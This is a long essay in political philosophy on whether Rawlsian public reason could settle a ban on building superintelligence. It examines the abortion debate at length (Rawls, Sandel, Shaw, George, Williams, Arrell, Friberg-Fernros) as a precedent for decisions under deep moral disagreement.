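# Public reason and superintelligence: the precedents of abortion, embryo research, cloning and germline editing

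## Public reason and the question of whether to build superintelligence

Public reason is the idea that laws on fundamental matters should rest on reasons that all citizens can accept as free and equal people, whatever their religion or philosophy. It has roots in Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and the American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave it the form that most later writers defend or attack. Rawls had in mind questions such as religious liberty and the right to vote. A newer question is whether people with irreconcilable views of human life could use shared reasons to agree on whether anyone may create superintelligence.

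Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban, uses nearly the same definition and notes that many leading AI companies aim to build it within the coming decade. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines it slightly more strictly, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The difference matters little, since both definitions require far more than matching a competent person, and more than beating every expert in a single field such as mathematics.

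People bring very different beliefs to the question of whether to build superintelligence. One person believes that God gave human beings charge of the earth, while another wants as much happiness in the universe as possible, whatever kind of mind experiences it. More discussion is unlikely to make them agree on what human life is for, yet they will live under the same law.

### The reasons citizens owe one another

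Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, called this situation reasonable pluralism. Free institutions normally produce many conflicting comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, moral or philosophical views that cover much of life, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Many of these doctrines are reasonable in Rawls's sense that their adherents accept constitutional democracy and its laws. Rawls thought people disagree because evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and different lives lead people to weigh the same considerations differently, rather than because of stupidity or bad faith. He called these difficulties the burdens of judgment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* entry lists them in full.

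On this account, citizens can offer one another political values instead of their doctrines. These are the values that all reasonable citizens share as citizens, and Rawls's examples include the common defense, the general welfare, equal basic liberties and equality of opportunity. A secular value is not necessarily a political one. Rawls counted political autonomy, which is legal independence and an equal share in political power, as a political value, but he excluded John Stuart Mill's ideal of a self-examined life because many religious citizens may reject it. By the same reasoning, neither a utilitarian who wants superintelligence because it would maximize happiness nor a preacher who opposes it on the basis of Genesis has yet given a public reason.

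A reason has to meet the criterion of reciprocity. People who propose terms of cooperation must think it at least reasonable for others to accept those terms as free and equal citizens, and not because somebody dominates or manipulates them. In Rawls's example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but no one could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons as an equal citizen.

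A duty of civility follows from this. Judges, officials and candidates for office should explain their positions on fundamental questions in terms of political values. Ordinary citizens fulfil the duty by thinking as if they were legislators and by holding officials to this standard. The duty is moral rather than legal, because a legal duty would violate freedom of speech. It does not apply to newspapers and other media, or to what Rawls called the background culture, the culture of churches, universities and the other associations of civil society.

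Under what Rawls called the proviso, public reason allows anyone to bring a religious or other comprehensive argument into political debate at any time, as long as they give sufficient political reasons in due course. He thought the Abolitionists and the Civil Rights Movement had met this condition, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. He didn't specify whether the political reasons must come the same day or may come later, or who has to supply them, and left these questions to good sense and practice.

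He also required completeness, meaning that political values alone should yield a reasonable answer to all or nearly all fundamental political questions. Otherwise citizens would have to fall back on their doctrines. But the reasonable answer need not be the same for everyone. Arguments in public reason may support opposed conclusions and end in a stand-off, which Rawls said could happen over abortion. Citizens should then vote for the ordering of political values that they sincerely find most reasonable. If they do, the outcome is legitimate law and binds even those who think it wrong.

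### Four ways to arrive at the same rule

Suppose the tenants of an apartment building adopt a rule: no loud music after ten. They might have got there in several ways.

A building's rule of quiet after ten at night might rest on an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for their own moral reasons. A devout family believes that God wants people to rest, a humanist nurse believes that neighbors owe one another consideration, and both conclude that everyone in the building is entitled to sleep. The rule might instead be a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. The people who give parties and the people who get up early are equally numerous, and each camp would impose its own hours if it could, but both prefer ten o'clock to a feud. The rule might also be a compromise, where one camp thinks nine is right, the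 other thinks eleven, and they settle on ten without either changing its mind. Or it might have passed by a vote of eleven to nine.

These arrangements look the same until five early risers move out and five party-givers move in. Under an overlapping consensus the rule survives, because nobody's reasons for it depended on how many tenants were on each side. Under a modus vivendi it is gone within the month, and under a bare majority it lasts until the next vote. A compromise could go either way, because tenants who feel they gave their word may keep it, while those who only wanted to avoid a fight will not. A compromise can therefore also be a modus vivendi, since the first term describes what people agreed to and the second describes why they keep to it.

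People have supported religious toleration both as a truce and out of conviction. Rawls wrote that Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries accepted it only as a modus vivendi, since either side would have imposed its faith if it had won. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right founded on human dignity, as known through revelation and reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* entry uses that declaration to show how an overlapping consensus works, because a Catholic who accepts it sees toleration as the best option, rather than a second-best one made necessary by other people's power.

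Rawls did not object to majority rule as such, but he thought a vote makes legitimate law only when the voters have followed public reason, and is otherwise a mere majority. His overlapping consensus was agreement on a whole political conception of justice, with its full set of rights and liberties. Agreement on one law about one technology is narrower and could rest on any of the four footings.

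### Agreement without shared reasons

Rawls wanted citizens to work out political principles from shared ideas first and connect them with their own doctrines afterwards. Some later philosophers, chiefly Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier, do not think the shared stage is necessary. In *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason*, Vallier (2010) contrasts the consensus view, on which only shared reasons can justify coercion, with the convergence view, on which unshared reasons also count, including those that come directly from a comprehensive doctrine.

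Consensus and convergence theorists can both start from the principle that a coercive law L has a public justification if and only if each member i of the public has sufficient reason Rᵢ to endorse L, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry puts it. Consensus theorists, at their strictest, require a single R that everyone shares. Convergence theorists accept a set {R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ}, which can include a different reason for each person. Similarly, a trade can suit both parties even if neither knows why the other wants it. A ban on superintelligence could have the same structure, with one citizen supporting it out of reverence for creation and another out of fear for wages.

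The reasons must still be intelligible, meaning that other people can see why a reason holds by the standards of the person who gives it. This requirement is much weaker than reciprocity. Calvin's reasons might meet it, but his law would still fail because Servetus had ample reason of his own to reject the law. Convergence protects people more by giving each of them something like a veto than by filtering arguments.

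Part of the attraction of convergence is that believers do not have to translate their convictions into political language. According to Billingham's *Consensus, Convergence, Restraint, and Religion*, a review of Vallier's 2014 book on the subject, Vallier frees ordinary citizens from any duty to hold back religious arguments, because one person's advocacy barely affects which laws pass, but he still requires restraint from legislators and judges. Billingham seems right to reply that if the argument about individual advocacy works, consensus theorists can use it too, so it gives no special support to convergence.

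Jonathan Quong, who defends the consensus view, thinks convergence invites insincerity, because people may offer others reasons they do not themselves think are good. Other critics say that citizens who hear only reasons they do not share get no assurance that their neighbors are committed to public reasoning. *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, which defends convergence, concedes that it is still a minority position.

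For superintelligence, the veto is probably the bigger problem. If anyone's intelligible reasons can defeat a law, few laws will survive. Gaus answered that most people prefer an imperfect rule to no rule. That is plausible for property or traffic, but a citizen who expects superintelligence to cure her child's disease may well prefer no rule to a ban. Many theorists in this tradition also hold a presumption in favor of liberty, under which only coercion needs justification. If a ban could not be justified, companies would be free to build superintelligence, and people who dread the result could not veto it unless building it counted as coercion. Some philosophers extend public reason to coercion by private parties, but training even a very dangerous model is hard to describe as coercion.

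### Why the question is a fundamental one

Rawls confined public reason to constitutional essentials, roughly the political rights and liberties that a written constitution may include, and to matters of basic justice, which concern how society's main institutions fit together and treat people. Critics have doubted that these can be cleanly separated from ordinary policy, since almost everything a government does affects somebody's rights or income. Most technology policy would count as ordinary wherever the line was drawn.

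Superintelligence would raise constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice if even part of what people expect from it is true. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, dangers to national security, and possibly human extinction. Civil liberties are constitutional essentials, and how people are to live if their labor loses its value is a question of basic justice. Extinction is more fundamental still, because Rawls assumed that political society continues indefinitely, and wrote that the idea of one day disbanding it was foreign to the conception. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10%.

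Another argument comes from within Rawls's theory. His "original position" is a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. *Existential risk and equal political liberty* argues that these people would care greatly about reducing existential risk. It then concludes that they have reason not to make democracy a requirement of justice, because nobody knows whether democracy minimizes that risk. Rawls would have strongly opposed this conclusion, and one can reject it while accepting that people in the original position would care greatly about existential risk.

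Creating superintelligence might also change the conditions under which citizens reason together. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that if such a system took part in government and citizens could not follow its reasoning, this would threaten the "public" part of public reason. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that even perfect prediction would not solve this problem, because people also need recognized procedures for contesting decisions and demanding reasons for them.

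Building superintelligence could even change who the citizens are. Rawls counted people as persons if they had two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system could in principle have both. They do not think current systems do, and they expect such powers to come only from deliberate design, though they think a system well below superintelligence could have them. Still, a decision that might add a new kind of member to the political community is a fundamental constitutional decision.

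Rawls's duties of public reason apply to officials and voters, but companies are trying to build superintelligence. On his account, a legislature owes the public a reason for the law that governs a laboratory, though the laboratory owes none for its experiments. When the stakes are this high, a decision not to regulate seems to require a public reason too. It is also unclear who belongs to the public. Theorists have mostly meant the citizens of one state and have tended to leave out future generations, but superintelligence would affect people far outside any one electorate.

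### Whether to build it, and which values to give it

Gabriel (2020) made an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, written at the AI company DeepMind. He took for granted that AI would be built, and asked which values it should have and who may choose them. He argued that finding the true moral theory would not help much, because its discoverers could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason, and writing it into powerful machines would impose it on people who disagreed. He instead looked for fair ways to choose principles. One candidate was a global overlapping consensus on human rights, which people already support on religious, contractual and welfare grounds.

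Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus might be premature. A survey of 84 documents on AI ethics had found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but substantial disagreement over what they meant. Companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America had little part in the debate.

Later writers still discuss which values AI should have, but they ask more about who has the authority to choose them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) starts from moral uncertainty. On its account, without proof that an AI's values are correct, its makers lack a theoretical justification for them, and democratic procedures are supposed to supply a political one. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar worry about the "constitutions" that companies write for their models.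 A company can write such a document with great care and publish it without having any democratic authority for its contents.

Agreement on values would not settle whether to build superintelligence, since two citizens may both want any superintelligence to respect human rights while one of them thinks nobody should build it. Compromise is also harder on whether to build than on values. Designers can mix values, and communities could perhaps run systems with different ones, but communities could not each decide separately whether superintelligence exists if its effects reach all of them. They could still negotiate, mostly over when to build it, under what conditions, and after whose consent.

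Disputes over the beginning and the making of human life have raised similar questions before, with four different outcomes. Abortion led to continuing conflict, with each side still trying to change the law. Embryo research led to compromise, in which each side accepts less than it thinks right but keeps its own view. Human cloning led to prohibition, a ban with no set end. Germline editing, which changes DNA that children inherit, led to a moratorium, a ban meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met.

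## Whether public reason can settle abortion

Rawls himself chose abortion as an example because political values seemed so unlikely to help with it. People's views on abortion usually depend on what they think a fetus is, which they tend to get from religion or philosophy. If citizens could settle the question with political values alone, his claim that public reason is complete would look strong. He gave the example a single footnote, and philosophers have argued over it ever since.

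### The footnote and Rawls's second thoughts

Completeness mattered to Rawls because he thought citizens must argue for laws from a political conception of justice, which is a worked-out view of their rights, liberties and fair shares. If they argued directly from a religious or philosophical doctrine, the political values would become what Rawls called puppets, controlled by the doctrine. He allowed for many such conceptions, which may rank the same values differently, but each has to be complete. He thought abortion was a constitutional essential or close to one, so the requirement applied to it too.

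In the footnote, which appeared in *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls named three political values that bear on abortion: respect for human life, what he called the ordered reproduction of society, and women's equality as citizens. Ordered reproduction refers to society's interest in the institutions that keep it going from one generation to the next, such as families, schools and public health services.

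Rawls believed that "any reasonable balance of these three values" would give a woman a qualified right to end her pregnancy in the first trimester. He argued that at this early stage the equality of women overrides the other values, and that it would have no substance without this right. He doubted that other political values would change the result. He thought a comprehensive doctrine that led people to deny the right would be unreasonable on this issue, and that denying it except after rape or incest might even be cruel and oppressive.

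Rawls did not explain why equality outweighs respect for life in the tenth week, or how anyone could work out the weights. He conceded this four years later, writing that the footnote expressed his opinion, "but my opinion is not an argument." He had meant only to illustrate that a doctrine conflicts with public reason when it cannot support a reasonable balance of political values. He pointed to a 1995 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson for a fuller argument, and added that he did not know whether a decisive one existed.

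Rawls also made his verdict conditional. Opposition to the right conflicts with public reason only if there is a reasonable argument for the right and no equally reasonable ordering of political values against it. He then cited a Catholic cardinal, Joseph Bernardin, who had opposed abortion in 1986 by appealing to public peace, the essential protection of human rights and the moral standards that a community commonly accepts. Rawls declined to judge the argument but said it was clearly a form of public reasoning. This is a large concession, because if Bernardin's ordering of the values is as reasonable as Rawls's, not every reasonable balance supports the right.

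### The incompleteness objection

Many critics think the trouble goes deeper than one badly defended example. Their argument, known as the incompleteness objection, has four premises:

1. Abortion is a fundamental political question, so citizens should settle it by public reason.
2. They cannot settle it without deciding the moral status of the fetus, that is, whether it matters for its own sake and what respect people owe it.
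3. Only comprehensive doctrines can tell them this.
4. Public reason does not let them rely on comprehensive doctrines.

If all four claims are true, citizens who follow public reason cannot answer a question that public reason requires them to answer. Rawls accepted that abortion is a fundamental question and that doctrines are inadmissible, so the dispute is over whether citizens need to know the fetus's moral status and whether they can determine it without relying on a doctrine.

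Sandel (1994), in *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book of the same name, argued that liberals can't defend abortion rights without addressing the moral status of the fetus. If the Catholic Church is right that human life in the morally relevant sense begins at conception, abortion is morally equivalent to murder. A defender of abortion rights would then have to explain why toleration and women's equality should prevail despite what Sandel put at 1.5 million deaths a year, much as a just-war theorist has to explain why a war is justified despite its civilian deaths. On this view, setting the question aside is reasonable only if one is already fairly confident that the Church is wrong. Sandel believed that abortion rights could be defended by showing a relevant moral difference between an early fetus and a child, and he wanted liberals to make that case instead of claiming they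 didn't need it.

He compared them to Stephen Douglas, who debated Abraham Lincoln in 1858. Douglas wanted national policy to be neutral on slavery and to let each territory decide. Lincoln replied that only someone who sees nothing wrong with slavery can be indifferent to whether people vote it up or down. The comparison seems to me less damaging to Rawls than Sandel thought, because enslaved people plainly had the two moral powers by which Rawls defined persons, and a fetus has neither. But Sandel also pointed out that Rawls drew his political values from ideas implicit in a democratic culture, and that American culture in 1858 was a poor source for them. The Constitution accommodated slavery, and the Supreme Court had recently held in *Dred Scott* that Black Americans were not citizens.

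Shaw (2011) argues in *Justice and the Fetus* that Rawls took a position on moral status as soon as he weighed fetal life against other political values. Nobody complains that a ban on murder gives absolute weight to human life and neglects other political values. People who believe that a fetus is a person see no more reason to weigh its life against women's equality than to weigh an adult's. Only someone who already thinks a fetus is worth less than a person would find it natural to do so. Shaw, who says he is not defending a pro-life position, concludes that political values can justify neither permitting abortion nor banning it.

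Shaw also rejects a popular argument, made by the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, that because the fetus's moral status is controversial, it cannot outweigh the uncontroversial evil of forcing a woman to stay pregnant. Shaw answers that if the fetus's status is uncertain, it is equally uncertain whether forcing her is evil. This goes too far, because forcing a woman to stay pregnant burdens her gravely whatever the fetus's moral status. That status affects only whether anything could justify the burden.

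Robert P. George, a Catholic legal philosopher at Princeton, objected in *Public Morality, Public Reason*, published in First Things, that Rawls never said why the law should leave the developing human being unprotected, and never answered the scientific and philosophical arguments for protecting it. George holds that these arguments are themselves public reasons. George and Wolfe set out one of them in *Natural Law and Public Reason*. When sperm and egg unite, they form a new organism, which then directs its own growth. It changes greatly on the way to adulthood but never becomes a different thing, so if the adult has a right not to be killed, the zygote had it too.

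George's argument is secular and anyone can follow it, but Rawls does not count every secular argument as a public reason. The step from "the same organism" to "the same rights" is moral philosophy that many reasonable people reject. George could fairly reply that the opposing view, on which rights depend on mental capacities, is just as contested. If public reason admitted both arguments, people could use it to debate abortion, but each side would claim to have won.

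George and Wolfe's idea of a middle ground suggests how little this would help. The political theorist Stephen Macedo had described abortion as a fairly close call between two well-reasoned positions and recommended compromise, citing *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 US Supreme Court decision that reaffirmed a right to abortion and has since been overruled. George and Wolfe's own middle ground was to prohibit abortion, help women through difficult pregnancies, make adoption easier and educate young people about sex. They admitted that this was simply the pro-life movement's position.

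### No answer, or several

*Public Reason and Abortion* (Arrell 2019) distinguishes two things critics may mean when they call public reason incomplete. They may mean that political values yield no answer at all, or that different orderings of those values yield several legitimate answers and nothing in public reason shows which is the most reasonable.

Rawls could accept that public reason supports several answers on abortion, since he thought such a stand-off should be settled by a vote. It would be much worse for him if public reason supported no answer, because voters would have nothing admissible to vote on. Suppose everyone agrees that human life deserves respect, but this shared idea does not settle how much respect a ten-week fetus deserves. A conscientious citizen could not then complete her own ordering of the values, let alone compare it with her neighbor's. Most versions of the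 incompleteness objection allege this kind of failure. Bernardin's argument is some evidence against them, since he reached a conclusion from political values, though he may have assumed something about the fetus without saying so.

### Leaving fetal life off the scales

Jeremy Williams, a political philosopher at the University of Birmingham, argues in *Public reason and prenatal moral status* (2016) that both Rawls and his critics misread what public reason means for abortion. He agrees with the critics that political values cannot reveal a fetus's moral status, but he thinks Rawls's rules still clearly imply that abortion should be legal with little or no restriction until birth.

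He starts from the rule that a value is political only if all reasonable citizens share it. Rawls defined reasonable citizens by their commitment to the freedom and equality of persons, to fair cooperation among them, and to public reason itself. Other values count as political if they follow from these commitments, as freedom of religion does. All of these values concern persons, and no fetus, at any stage, has a sense of justice or a conception of the good.

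Respect for human life matters in the abortion debate only if it covers human beings who are not persons in Rawls's sense, since the other values already cover those who are. But a citizen could accept everything on Rawls's list and deny that anyone owes respect to a non-person, without contradicting herself or rejecting democracy. Reasonable citizens therefore do not all share this value, and Rawls was wrong to call it political. Some citizens may hold it very deeply, as some hold a religious ideal of monogamy, but they cannot use it to justify a law on a fundamental question.

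Williams rejects two other arguments for giving fetal life weight in public reason. The first is that a fetus has an interest in continuing to live. Whether it does depends on what makes a life go well, and reasonable people disagree about that. If something can be good for a being only when the being desires it, a fetus has no interest in its future, because it cannot conceive of having one, but if flourishing is objective, even an early embryo might have such an interest. The second argument is that human life is valuable in itself. But Rawls would not let citizens rely on Kant's view that autonomy is valuable in itself, so treating life differently would be inconsistent.

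Citizens must therefore ignore claims about the fetus's moral status without denying them, just as they ignore the claim that God commands a certain policy. In practice, though, claims that everyone must ignore have no effect on the law, which ends up the same as if everyone believed that a fetus had no moral status. Williams points out that strict limits on argument can make public reason more decisive by removing the considerations that make a decision hard.

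He looks for other political reasons that might restrict abortion and finds them weak. An interest in ordered reproduction would count against contraception as much as against abortion, and a government that needs more people could encourage immigration or pay parents. The claim that abortion leads to a general disregard for life lacks evidence. Concern for disabled people, for the social standing of women, or for fathers might justify rules against some abortions. But such rules would not address what troubles most opponents of late abortion, because they would let a woman end a pregnancy in the ninth month so long as the father did not object or she was not selecting against a particular trait.

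The obvious difficulty is that infants also lack the two moral powers. Rawls dealt with this by treating children as future citizens and saying that people enter political society at birth. Williams observes that drawing the line at birth protects newborns and excludes fetuses. Future generations are not a counterexample either, because people can have duties now based on the rights others will have once they exist, whereas an aborted fetus never acquires such rights.

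Williams thinks that adding respect for human life to Rawls's criteria for reasonable citizens would go against the theory's purpose. Some people who fully accept liberal democracy would then count as unreasonable because they did not share one contested moral belief.

Williams means this as a criticism of public reason. Most supporters of abortion rights want some limit late in pregnancy, and he thinks a theory that inclines so heavily against any limit has a serious problem, both because the result seems morally wrong and because citizens would find it hard to stay loyal to rules that produced it. He admits that a committed Rawlsian could accept the result and give up the belief that the state may protect fetal life for its own sake, but he thinks the Rawlsian would have to give up more with each further issue on which public reason gives this kind of answer.

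He does believe that some questions have no determinate answer in public reason. In *Death and Consensus Liberalism*, he discusses the legal definition of death, which settles when surgeons may remove vital organs. He argues that political values are compatible with a broad range of definitions and give officials no reasoned way to choose among them, so on Rawls's view the choice becomes intolerably arbitrary. On abortion, by contrast, he thinks public reason gives a definite answer that hardly anyone would accept.

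I find Williams's argument hard to fault if his short list of shared commitments is the right one. Rawls's list was evidently longer, since it included respect for human life. If citizens of liberal democracies share more than the idea of free and equal persons cooperating fairly, they might also share a commitment to some protection for the fetus.

### Counting fetal life from viability

Arrell replies that Williams's argument holds for early pregnancy but fails from viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb with medical help. In his view, reasonable citizens can all agree to treat a viable fetus as a member of political society, with the basic protections that a newborn has, so respect for its life becomes a political value. Before viability, citizens disagree about whether the fetus is owed anything and cannot resolve the matter without appealing to their doctrines,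 so respect for its life does not count as a political value. The value therefore begins at a certain week rather than growing gradually as the pregnancy advances.

Arrell's main argument adapts a comparison from Shaw. A baby is born at 22 weeks and survives in intensive care. A fetus is still in the womb at 23 weeks, and its mother may legally end the pregnancy in Britain, where the general limit for abortion is 24 weeks. The fetus is older and more developed than the baby, yet only the baby has a right to life. Arrell argues that if everyone agrees that killing the baby should be a crime, consistency requires them to protect the fetus too.

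Arrell adds evidence about what citizens of liberal democracies actually accept. In 2018, Irish voters chose between keeping a near-total constitutional ban on abortion and repealing it, with a proposed law to permit abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Nobody offered them unrestricted abortion until birth, and Arrell sees no sign that they wanted it. Most liberal democracies that allow abortion on request do not allow it for healthy fetuses after viability. He concludes that public reason permits elective abortion before viability and forbids it afterwards, and that Rawls was more or less right.

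Arrell's position fits ordinary opinion far better than the one Williams draws from Rawls, but I think it has a weaker claim to be Rawls's. Unlike the premature baby, the older fetus is inside a woman whose freedom is also at stake. Shaw grants that this point has some force but sets it aside as irrelevant to Rawls's account of who is a citizen, though it is relevant to what the law should be. Widespread agreement also does not make a value political in Rawls's sense. Somebody who accepts every liberal freedom and thinks that abortion should be legal until birth holds an unpopular view, but she has not rejected democracy or her fellow citizens' equality, and Arrell has to call her unreasonable. The Irish example also shows how quickly widespread agreement can shift. In 1983 Irish voters put the equal right to life of mother and unborn into their constitution, and 35 years later they removed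 it.

Arrell accepts that what reasonable citizens share may change from one generation to the next, and he points out that Rawls did too. He also concedes that viability is morally arbitrary, since a fetus does not suddenly acquire moral status when a machine could keep it alive. He thinks this does no harm to his argument, because citizens need to agree only on whom the law protects, not on when moral status begins. If artificial wombs made first-trimester fetuses viable, the legal limit would move only if citizens came to share the view that younger fetuses deserve protection. This is a sensible answer, but it means that the citizens' agreement sets the limit, and viability is only the point on which they currently agree.

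Arrell and Shaw also quote a passage from Rawls's first book, *A Theory of Justice*, which gives the full protection of justice to any being with the capacity for moral personality, "whether or not it is yet developed." Arrell reads it as a sign that Rawls might have accepted viable fetuses as members. But the Catholic legal philosopher John Finnis applies it to embryos as well, and on his reading it would rule out the early abortions that Arrell and Rawls both wanted to allow.

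### Whether a permissive law can avoid contested doctrine

Rawls, Williams and Arrell all assume that citizens can justify at least some abortions without relying on a comprehensive doctrine. In *Abortion and the Limits of Political Liberalism*, Friberg-Fernros (2010) argues that citizens cannot. He grants Rawls that any doctrine that denies a first-trimester right to abortion is unreasonable, so he cannot simply point out that strict Catholics disagree. He has to find reasonable doctrines that conflict with a permissive law.

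Friberg-Fernros first examines two defenses that rest on uncertainty. In a 1995 article that Rawls recommended, Thomson argues that nobody has a conclusive reason either to grant a fertilized egg a right to life or to deny it one. She concludes that the side that wants to use force against women loses, because it has not proved its case. He objects that Thomson has not avoided the question of moral status, because she judges that no answer to it is conclusive, which contradicts liberals who are certain that an embryo has no rights. This objection seems weak, since those liberals would still get the law they want, and any judgment that the evidence is inconclusive will contradict somebody who finds it conclusive.

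His objection to Lawrence Torcello is stronger. Torcello argued in 2009 that when the fetus's status is uncertain, caution favors the woman, whose status nobody doubts. Because this argument permits abortion throughout pregnancy, it conflicts with the view that a fetus becomes a person by degrees and deserves more protection as it grows. That moderate view is part of several religious traditions and is compatible with a right to early abortion.

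Another way to avoid the question is to argue that the status of the fetus makes no difference. In a 1971 article, Thomson asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist whose kidneys have failed and who will die unless he can use theirs for nine months. Thomson thought it would be permissible to disconnect the violinist, even though he is a person. She argued by analogy that a woman may end a pregnancy that resulted from rape, or one that threatens her life, even if the fetus is a person.

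Friberg-Fernros replies that this brings in other disputed doctrines. Many people believe that killing is worse than letting die, and some methods of abortion clearly kill the fetus. Many also accept the doctrine of double effect, which allows someone to cause a harm they foresee but not one they intend, even as a means to a good end. People who hold these views would permit fewer abortions, and fewer methods, than people who reject them. Everyone might agree that a woman may save her own life, but a legislature has to side with one group or the other when it specifies what a doctor may do to save her.

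He concludes that the duty of civility may be impossible to fulfil, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. He would replace the duty with an ambition to rely on the least disputed premises citizens can find. He also considers taking abortion off the list of fundamental questions, which would free citizens to vote according to their doctrines, but he rejects this because the law might then swing from a total ban in one parliament to legal infanticide in the next. His own proposal doesn't specify how to measure which premise is least disputed. If the measure is how many people reject a premise, majority opinion decides what counts as a public reason, and Rawls designed public reason partly to prevent that.

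### One pregnancy under five rules

Suppose a healthy woman wants to end a healthy pregnancy at 10, 26 or 38 weeks. E is the weight of women's equality, L the weight of respect for the fetus's life, and R the weight of ordered reproduction, which counts slightly in favor of births. The law should permit the abortion if E > L + R. None of these writers uses numbers; the ones here are invented to make the rules easier to compare. E is 10 and R is 1 throughout, so the law should permit the abortion whenever L is below 9.

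| Rule | Value of L | 10 weeks | 26 weeks | 38 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls's footnote | Below 9 in the first trimester on any reasonable view, open after that | Permit | Open | Open |
| George and Wolfe | 100 from conception, the same as for an adult | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| Williams, on what Rawls's rules imply | 0 until birth | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Arrell | 0 before viability, 100 after it | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |
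| Friberg-Fernros, if civility is a strict duty | No admissible value | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

If the weight of women's equality, E, is halved to 5 or doubled to 20, George and Wolfe still forbid all three abortions, the rule that Williams describes still permits all three, and Arrell still draws the line at viability. Under these rules, the result depends on whether fetal life may be counted, and from what week. The weight of women's equality hardly matters, even though the debate is supposed to be about how to balance it against fetal life.

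Only the footnote requires citizens to weigh values. With E at 5, a reasonable citizen would have to value a ten-week fetus at less than 4 for Rawls's verdict to hold, and he gave no method for checking whether she should. The row for Friberg-Fernros is odd for a different reason, which is that a legislature cannot enact "no verdict." If it passes no law against abortion, abortion is legal, even at 38 weeks.

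### Deciding by leaving out

An essay in The New York Review of Books similarly argues that judges cannot say what constitutional rights one person has without first deciding who else has rights that a state must or may recognize. The essay separates this legal question from the metaphysical one, since someone could believe that a fetus has a soul from conception and still conclude that the Constitution gives it no rights that compete with a woman's. Judges can therefore avoid theology, but they still have to decide whom the law protects, and if they decline to consider the fetus at all, they treat it as unprotected.

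The same thing can happen to any being whose moral status is disputed and whose protection would limit what other people may do. Williams finds an example in Rawls's remarks on animals, which suggest that political values alone would leave humans free to use animals as they like. Rawls avoided that conclusion by saying that the treatment of animals is not a fundamental question, so citizens may vote on it according to their other values. He could not say this about abortion, and it would be hard to say about AI systems if their moral status became a serious political question.

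Leaving moral status out of the argument favors permitting abortion only because liberals usually take for granted that the state needs a reason to restrict people but not to leave them alone. Suppose instead that anyone who wanted to end a human life at any stage first had to show, in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, that it had no moral status. Nobody could show this without relying on a comprehensive doctrine, so leaving moral status out would then forbid abortion from conception.

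## How abortion law is decided when argument does not produce agreement

A legislature cannot wait for citizens to agree about the moral status of the fetus. It either passes a new abortion law or leaves the old one in force, and people who think the law gravely wrong have to live under it either way. Rawls and his critics disagree about what could give those people a reason to accept the law. The histories of the United States, Germany and Ireland suggest when such people accept it in practice.

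### Voting at a stand-off

Rawls called a deadlock within public reason a "stand-off", a term he took from the philosopher Philip Quinn. He did not count stand-offs against public reason, because they also occur in scientific and everyday reasoning. He compared citizens with judges, who still have to decide a case when they find the legal arguments evenly balanced, and who would violate their duty if they simply followed their own politics. Citizens likewise still have to vote, and they would violate reciprocity if they simply fell back on their religion or philosophy. The comparison is loose, because citizens are supposed to vote for the ranking of political values they sincerely find most reasonable, and judges have to set aside something close to that.

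The majority's ranking then becomes legitimate law, even if it is wrong, provided that the constitution is reasonably just and that officials, supported by other reasonable citizens, vote sincerely and in accordance with public reason.

Rawls's example of a losing side was Roman Catholics who argue in public reason against a right to abortion and fail to win a majority. They may keep arguing, since no question in public reason is ever closed for good. They may also state the religious basis of their dissent while accepting the law, as pacifist Quakers do, which Rawls called witnessing. They may not resist by force, because that would impose their own doctrine on a majority that is not unreasonable in rejecting it.

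Nobody can check whether several million voters are sincere, so it is hard to tell whether any real vote meets these conditions. Rawls also assumed that citizens mostly elect representatives, and he thought referendums rarely concerned fundamental questions, but abortion has been a large exception.

### The freedom to abstain

Rawls added that Catholics who lose the vote "need not themselves exercise the right to abortion." A permissive law lets a woman who thinks abortion is wrong live by that belief, whereas a ban forces a woman to stay pregnant even if she thinks abortion is permissible. This difference helps explain why many liberals see permission as the milder imposition.

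Pro-life writers reply that abortion harms a third party. Finnis (1998), in *Public Reason, Abortion, and Cloning*, compares abortion to slave-owning, as a basic injustice to people whom the law has left unprotected. An abolitionist would not have been satisfied to hear that he need not own slaves himself, and Finnis calls the equivalent answer on abortion "derisory." The liberal philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in Rose's *Abortion and Public Reason*, concedes that the liberal argument for abortion rights can reach its limit with some opponents. Nagel thought many had more nuanced views, perhaps including Catholics who defend the legal right while believing abortion to be wrong.

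Finnis is right that the freedom to abstain addresses the complaint of people who say the law makes them take part in something wicked, but not the complaint of people who object on behalf of somebody else. The two sides disagree about whether there is somebody else. The freedom is even less useful when nobody can decline the effects of an activity, as may be true of superintelligence.

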